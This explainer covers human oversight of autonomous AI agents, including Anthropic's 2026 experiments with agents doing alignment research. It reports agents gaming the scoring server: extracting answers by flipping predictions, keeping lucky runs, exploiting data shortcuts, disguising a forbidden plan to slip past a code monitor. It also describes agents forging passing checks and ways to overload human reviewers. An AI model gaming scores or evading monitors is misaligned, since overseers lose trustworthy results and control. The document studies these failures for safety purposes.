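# Human oversight of AI systems that conduct AI research or operate unattended

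## What oversight means when no person watches each action

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Systems that conduct AI research and systems that operate unattended do not fit the usual picture of oversight, in which a person accepts or refuses each action the system proposes.

One kind of AI that works without a person watching each action is AI that does research on AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists work that AI already does in this field: machine-learning engineering, low-level code for AI chips, the search for new algorithms, and whole research projects from the first idea to the written paper. People could in principle check all of it, but AI produces it much faster than anyone can read it, and a mistake that slips through may end up inside the next AI system. The other kind is AI that runs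 machines, such as a spacecraft or a chemical plant, far away, around the clock or faster than people react, so the person in charge can't always follow what it does. Both kinds are already in use. A Mars rover has driven routes that AI planned, and OpenAI's agents were involved in the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a code editor, a computer or a machine's controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. It also makes agents hard to oversee, because each step depends on the outcome of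 the last, so nobody can list the steps beforehand.

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. Many models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system reads this text, called the chain of thought, and flags dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. The text is useful evidence, but Reid and colleagues note that it can differ from the strategy the model then acts on, and that monitoring may push agents towards hidden codes if the monitor's rules conflict with the agents' objectives.

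Such monitors look for behaviours like reward hacking, where an AI system gets a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. For instance, a coding agent that must make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail.

A safe state is a condition a system can fall back to and remain in without causing damage until people respond. For example, a lift reaches a safe state when it stops at the nearest floor and opens its doors.

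Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and train more capable successors, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than itself. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can run through a whole research organisation of agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. The process is under way only if the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next, which a growing share of AI work in the organisation does not by itself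 show.

### Three forms of oversight

Under approval before action, a person must accept each plan or action before the system carries it out, just as some firms require a manager's signature on every payment. Engineers call this a "human in the loop".

Supervision with power to stop means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An everyday example is a driving instructor with a second brake pedal.

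Under bounded autonomy, people set limits before the task starts and audit records after it ends, and the system acts alone in between. A parent does something similar by giving a teenager a payment card with a weekly limit and reading the statement at the end of the month.

A single product can combine all of these. OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, asked its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. The example comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

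These forms of oversight have different drawbacks. Approval catches an error before it has any effect, but it requires a person's attention at every step and keeps the machine waiting. Supervision lets the machine run at its own speed, but it works only if the watcher is quick enough. Bounded autonomy takes almost no attention during the task, but it relies entirely on the limits, and the machine can still make mistakes within them, just as a teenager who can't overspend a card can still buy the wrong thing with it.

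### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions for any of these arrangements to work in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and draws on psychology, law and philosophy as well as computing. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that somebody is assigned and trained to do it, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

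Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene successfully, the overseer needs permission to act, the skill and willingness to do so, and a correct understanding of the situation. There must also be an action that would address the risk in time and with acceptable downsides.

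An overseer needs information, understanding, authority and time. In one of the framework's examples, a radiologist oversees software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist needs to see the scan as well as the software's probability score, know enough to recognise a wrong score, have the right to overrule it, and have more than a few seconds per patient. If any one of these is missing, the radiologist is still responsible for the diagnosis but can no longer prevent errors, a situation Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

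The framework divides oversight into layers that run at different speeds. A radiologist corrects a single report in real time. A developer watches the software's accuracy over many patients and retrains it when it drifts, and a compliance officer can demand retraining when patient reports point to a breach of the rules. These layers matter for systems that nobody can follow live. According to the framework, real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and people may then have to rely on guardrails built in before deployment.

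The paper applies the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and finds gaps in oversight. In the hiring case, two official overseers might each have left the job to the other. This is good evidence that the framework helps planners think, but the paper does not measure whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

### The timing condition

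Of the four needs, time is the easiest to put into numbers. The time to harm is the time from the start of a dangerous course of action to damage that nobody can undo. People can prevent the harm only if

$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{signal}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{action}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The left side is the response time. The signal term covers the time it takes the news to reach a person and the person's order to get back.

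In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs a small waterworks at night and, because of a faulty sensor, begins to overfill a chemical tank that will spill in 12 minutes. An alarm goes off after 2 minutes. Messages to and from the engineer on call take 1 minute in total, the engineer needs 6 minutes to work out what is happening, and the valve takes 2 minutes to close. The valve is therefore closed after 11 minutes, in time to prevent the spill. If the engineer was asleep and needs 5 more minutes, the valve closes after 16 minutes, which is too late.

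Designers can change either side of the inequality. If they halve the speed of the pump, the tank takes 24 minutes to spill. The alarm may then trip after 4 minutes instead of 2, which brings the sleepy engineer's total to 18 minutes, still soon enough to prevent the spill. In other settings, a single delay rules out stopping an action in time. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can brake for a rover in the middle of a drive.

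*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, argues that the right way to shut down a failing process depends on how quickly the failure develops. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, the operator can shut it down by hand. If the failure runs its course within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the shutdown must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot provide this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the paper concludes that the process should not be built.

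The simplest automatic response is a shutdown, which is a safe state for many plants. An aircraft can't safely shut down in flight, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it and keep it flying.

Bainbridge also gave a reason to allow ample time for the decision. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas an engineer woken by an alarm starts without that preparation.

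For agents that do AI research, the time between an action and the harm it causes is uncertain. An agent with a network connection might send out a confidential file in seconds, while a flaw it introduces into a later model's training might do no damage for months. A review at the end of the week could catch the flaw but would come too late to stop the leak.

### The volume condition

Similar arithmetic applies to reading. If *N* agents each produce *p* pages of records a day, and each of *R* reviewers can read *c* pages a day with care, people can read everything only if

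$$N \times p \le R \times c$$

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each produce 150 pages a day, and employs 10 reviewers who can each read 300 pages a day. The reviewers can read only 3,000 of the 30,000 pages produced daily. To read everything, the company would need 90 more reviewers. Alternatively, it could use software to select which pages people read. If the software flags 5% of the pages, the reviewers can read all 1,500 of those and spend the rest of the day on a random sample of the others. A dangerous page that the software missed then has about a 1 in 19 chance of being read by a reviewer.

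Reid and colleagues call this condition oversight saturation and warn that it can set in long before any visible failure. Reviewers begin to trust the output, stop forming their own view of the task, and approve by reflex. Because attention is limited, Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer and slow or pause agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest reserving human review for actions that are novel, irreversible or high in impact, and planting known errors in the queue to count how many the reviewers catch. This last measure seems the most valuable because it tests the reviewers as well as the agents.

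Asking people to review more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. One guard sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. Turan argues that by the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a dangerous action through.

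Turan then simulated the effect on 125 deliberately difficult actions, with a reviewer who is reliable for 25 reviews and then tires. In the simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious request among dozens of harmless ones. All of this assumes that reviewers tire as they do in the model. Turan did not test human reviewers, and the guard was poor at judging these hard cases, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the percentages.

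*The Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted them more often. Users seem to shift from approving actions towards supervising the agent as they gain experience, but these measurements don't establish whether they interrupt at the right moments.

### What automation leaves to people

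More reviewers and better alarms would not solve the central problem in Bainbridge's paper. A designer who regards the human operator as slow and unreliable automates whatever can be automated, leaving the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over an automated plant is harder than running it by hand was. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need to take unusual actions and have more skill than average. But manual skill decays without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, which people build only by acting and seeing what follows. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire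 those skills.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. And if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

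Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that is not feasible, practice on a simulator.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents. They cite early evidence that experienced developers who supervise coding agents assume that the agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct once it passes its tests. Their position paper relies on other people's studies, several of them small or recent, and does not establish how fast overseers lose their skill. The mechanism is still plausible, and AI research looks exposed to it, because a scientist who has stopped designing experiments will in time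 become a worse judge of experiments that an agent designs.

Bainbridge also notes, more hopefully, that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is rushing them. This favours putting human effort before and after the machine's work, when there is time to think. The machine then has to be built for that kind of oversight.

### Design principles for agents

A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* collects ten principles for such design, drawn from developers' documents, research and government frameworks in several jurisdictions.

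| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions that its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | People can tell which agent did what, and on whose behalf |
| Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct the agent's decisions and actions from records that reveal tampering |
| Validated deployment | Developers test the agent to a standard that matches its autonomy and its setting |
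| Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand attacks, such as instructions hidden in material it reads, and recover from them |
| Multi-agent stability | Failures do not spread or build up among agents that interact |
| Runtime assurance | Independent monitoring checks that the agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent, and it cannot tamper with the controls |
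| Legibility | People can understand the agent's plans and choices |
| Human oversight | People decide at defined points, which depend on an action's risk and reversibility |

Several of these supply what an overseer needs. Auditability provides information and legibility provides understanding. The companion report separates the two because a complete log of ten thousand commands may still leave a reader with no idea what the agent was trying to do. Interruptibility gives the overseer a way to exercise authority. The stop mechanism has to sit outside the agent's own reasoning and beyond its reach. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as deleting a database, which is why there is also a call for ways to roll actions back.

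Least privilege limits how much harm an agent can do before anyone responds. Its most familiar tool is the sandbox, which must restrict both files and network connections because a compromised agent can use whichever is left open to get around the restriction on the other. Control engineers use the term "runtime assurance" more narrowly, for a simple, verified checker that can override a complex controller while it operates.

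The tenth principle lets operators relax approval requirements over time, giving an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. But good performance under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a rare emergency, and the operators Bainbridge described lost their skill during similarly uneventful periods.

Agreement among companies and governments shows that the principles are practical enough to adopt. It is weaker evidence that they prevent accidents, and the companion report calls its findings exploratory. The controls address agents that malfunction or that someone has misused or compromised, but not an agent that works as its engineers built it and pursues the wrong goal effectively. The companion report also leaves self-improving agents as an open problem, because an agent that changes itself may no longer have the properties that people tested before deployment.

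## Anthropic's experiments with AI agents that run alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two experiments in which agents built on its Claude models did this research without a person approving their steps. Software scored every method the agents tried, and the researchers relied mainly on those scores to tell good work from bad. The experiments are therefore a good test of how far a score can replace a human reader.

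### The problem and the score

The first experiment, published in April 2026, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong AI model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models: a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, the student is given two replies to a chat message and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and a student that copies the labels also learns the mistakes. A good method gets the student to use what it already knows so that it doesn't repeat the teacher's mistakes.

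The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, a PGR of 0.75. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

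### Nine agents and 800 hours

Two of the researchers first set a human baseline by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23. With the invented accuracies above, the student would get 64.6% right.

The team then started nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 in its own sandbox. The sandboxes held tools for training models and the code for the baseline methods, but not the correct answers to the training or test questions. To test a method, an agent trained the student and sent the student's predictions to a scoring server outside the sandbox, which returned the PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store. The team kept these records outside the sandboxes so no agent could delete them by accident.

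People had chosen the problem, the models, the data and the score. They also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that read a model's internal workings, or changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and chose what to try next on their own. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that agents without starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, because it kept them from testing an idea in a small experiment before committing to a full training run.

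One method the agents found checks each of the teacher's labels against the student's internal representation of the data. If examples that the student represents similarly have the same label, the label is probably correct. The method trains the student on the half of the examples whose labels are best supported, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues could still understand ideas like this one, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

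After the agents had worked for five days and a combined 800 hours, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97, which corresponds to 79.4% in the invented example. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with 0.23 somewhat favors the agents, because the two researchers were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. This in effect turned the test questions into practice questions, so results on fresh data are better evidence.

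### Whether the methods transferred

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods to new tasks, in which the student judges whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's guesses before any training, which were much poorer for code.

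The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the model's score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so nobody knows how the best one would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, and they tested only one simple way of drawing it. Still, a method that recovers most of the gap between two small models may help little with full-sized commercial models.

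### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and told the student to always pick it. On the code task, agents wrote tests, ran the programs and saw which ones worked. Wen and colleagues had collected these programs from many AI models so that no single model's style would reveal the answers, but one agent learned to group the programs by the model that wrote them and favour the groups that were more often correct. None of these tricks uses the weak teacher, so a high score achieved with them provides no evidence about how to supervise a stronger system.

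Two other hacks exploited the scoring server. In the first, an agent repeated a training run with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it. In the second, agents extracted correct answers by submitting their predictions, flipping one and submitting again. If the score went up, the flipped answer was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of, for which six submissions are enough.

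Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was very tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks returned. A limit also doesn't prevent the shortcuts in the mathematics and code data, which need no extra submissions. Harder test questions didn't expose those shortcuts either, because the harder questions contained the same patterns.

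None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The team disqualified the hacked entries it detected and ran the main search on the chat task because it was the hardest to hack. Anthropic concluded that automated research needs tests the agents can't tamper with, and people who inspect the methods as well as the results.

### The August 2026 follow-up

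Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built a stricter environment and gave the agents a more practical job. They picked ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy, which is the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. A run went as follows:

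1. Four other agents surveyed the research literature and wrote up the known methods.
2. Each research agent chose an idea and described it in a short paper, before it had any results to explain away.
3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
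5. A separate program tested the trained model and posted its score where all five agents could see it.
6. The agents started again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising.

This design closed some of the earlier loopholes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could no longer flip answers one at a time. The operating system also blocked the agents from accessing one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), which the researchers used to test whether a method worked on material no agent had trained for.

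The score works much like the PGR. For each of three to five benchmarks, it measures what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so an agent can't neglect the hardest benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero.

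The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods mostly held up when tested with Petri, a tool in which one AI model puts another through difficult conversations and a judge model grades the second model's behaviour. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

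Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to write down a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' best. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

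In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Opus's alignment training. This is close to one step of recursive self-improvement, though it concerned the successor's behaviour, not its capability. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The trial covered only those ten failures, so it does not show that 60 hours of automated work can replace the rest of that training.

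The agents still cheated, but apparently rarely. After each run, AI monitors read the agents' full records, including their chains of thought, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery". In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approved the code. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

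### Whether an objective score makes the research safe

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate. In the first version of their paper, they reasoned that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they attribute this safety to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". They also added "largely" to their claim that the methods preserve the models' general abilities.

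The claim has some merit, because a well-written paper may persuade a tired reviewer that a useless method works, but it can't raise a benchmark score. The hidden benchmark and the larger models are also checks that many of the April hacks would have failed.

But people decide what a benchmark measures, and an agent can raise a score in ways they did not anticipate. The appendices to the first version contain several examples. In one large run, agents worked on all ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method got 48 points out of 100, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added a check, which rejected the method. The best method that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 methods rejected in that run, 69 failed the refusal check. Without it, a less useful model would have ranked first and been reported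 as safer.

The check on general abilities was weaker. It used three tests, covering knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and rejected a method only if scores dropped by too much to attribute to chance. Because the tests had few questions, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them, but all ten passed the check.

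The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It also transferred well to a second test, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a third and made the model worse on a fourth. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. In the Petri audit for deception, the winning method did no better than one from the middle of the rankings. A method from the very bottom left the model more deceptive than no training, even though its benchmark score was positive. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so the pattern is uncertain.

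The benchmark is objective in that it applies the same test to every method. The research still depends on the judgement of the people who chose the tests and the checks.

### Research that a score cannot judge

Much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, while a fuzzy task has none and experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for people to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper is about the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, which it calls hard to supervise.

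Deciding what a test result means is one such task. Testing a powerful AI system where it could do serious damage is unsafe, so researchers test it in artificial settings and have to judge how far the results apply to real ones.

Another is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies each find that a new system is safe, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 1 in 10 chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10. Studies by copies of one AI model are likely to share more assumptions than studies by different people.

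Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could get such tasks wrong without anyone noticing, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

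The paper makes an argument and does not measure how often such errors occur. It doesn't contradict the two experiments, since it cites the PGR as an example of a measure that people devised and agents then optimised. It warns about a later stage, when agents also devise the measures and a flaw in one affects all the research that uses it.

Tests of agents on less clear-cut research support the distinction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well in Anthropic's follow-up. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the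 same faults during the work, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading, so it can't show how often agents fail. Newer models may also do better.

Agents are also more likely to fake results when nothing checks them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that some agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often on open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic test.

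Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong supervision will eventually narrow the gap. If a weak teacher can reliably train a strong student, people might use the same methods to train agents to judge fuzzy research. Bowkis and colleagues object that any such plan requires someone to check that the training carried over by grading the agent's work on the fuzzy task, which people can't reliably do. The mixed results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 are a reason to take this objection seriously, because the method failed to transfer even there, where researchers could at least measure the failure.

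### Oversight when the score is the main check

Both experiments are cases of bounded autonomy, though in the second one AI monitors took on part of the checking.

| Task | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem and the score | People | People |
| Choose the starting direction | People, in vague terms | Agents, in the main runs |
| Approve a method before training | Nobody | AI monitors |
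| Look for cheating | People, who disqualified entries | AI monitors, after each run |
| Test the winners on new material | People | People, with automated audits |

People contributed most by designing the scoring. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses to check that the answers were right and that the benchmark brought out the behaviour it was meant to test. Human help with the research itself added little. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own.

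Human direction seems to matter more when someone still has to design a good scoring method than once one exists. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create benchmarks for AI research agents. The one it made unaided was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When a person supplied detailed instructions and a selection of source material, Opus 5 scored 66 on one of the resulting benchmarks and 84 on another. A single sentence of direction helped less. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but the result fits the follow-up.

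There are also too many methods for people to read them all. At half an hour each, one person would need about 20 working weeks to read the 1,601 from the follow-up. The AI monitors make the volume manageable, but the monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the research agents. If the monitor and the agents share a blind spot, the monitor will approve the mistakes that result from it. Chen and colleagues did not test for this. A monitor from a different developer or a person reading a random sample would be a more independent check.

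Human overseers have more time here than in a plant or a vehicle. As long as the sandbox contains the agents, a bad method does no harm until somebody uses it to train a model that other people rely on. Few methods get that far, so people have time to read those closely and can require approval before anyone uses them.

A careful reader at that stage still depends on tests that check for the right things. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with nothing to improve against. Anthropic had a related problem with its own models. It wrote in its assessment of a set of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a faulty hacking exercise that an agent cannot solve without going out of bounds.

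## AI agents in the daily research of Anthropic and OpenAI

In Anthropic's alignment experiments, people set up the problem and gave the agents a score to aim for. Everyday AI research is messier, because researchers also have to fix crashed training runs, debate which idea to try next and change code that many colleagues depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI now give much of this work to agents too, and in 2026 both companies published figures on how much.

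### What Anthropic measured

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure may be slightly low because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author. But it counts lines, so it doesn't show who decided what the code should do or whether anyone read it.

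In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have attempted before. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years.

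Anthropic also gives every new model the same speed test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster. The test is better for comparing models, and only on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

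Choosing what to do next is more central to research. To measure how well models do this, Anthropic searched its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

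Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the researcher chose badly at one decision in ten, a model that won 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would beat the researcher about 24% of the time, so it would be useful for a second opinion but would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

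### From lines of code to the pace of research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, worked out what eight times as much code might mean for a researcher's total output. The simplest of Kwa's models is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where *M* is the growth in code, *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and *U* is the growth in their total output. If coding took half their time, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

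The real gain is smaller if AI uses more lines of code to do the same job, or if researchers ask for code of little value. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Research also needs computing power, which faster coding does not supply. According to a formula Kwa cites, if researchers produced 2.8 times as much, AI research as a whole would move only about 1.8 times as fast.

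People's own estimates of their productivity are often higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that an outside party should ideally question Anthropic's staff.

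METR did so later that year. Its team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies largely on a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

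The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Some speed-up seems likely, but "twice as fast" is a rough figure.

Outsiders can't check the speed-up, either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2 in the public version of its own August report, but in the private version called it plausible that the company had already exceeded that. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor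 of 1.97.

### What OpenAI measured

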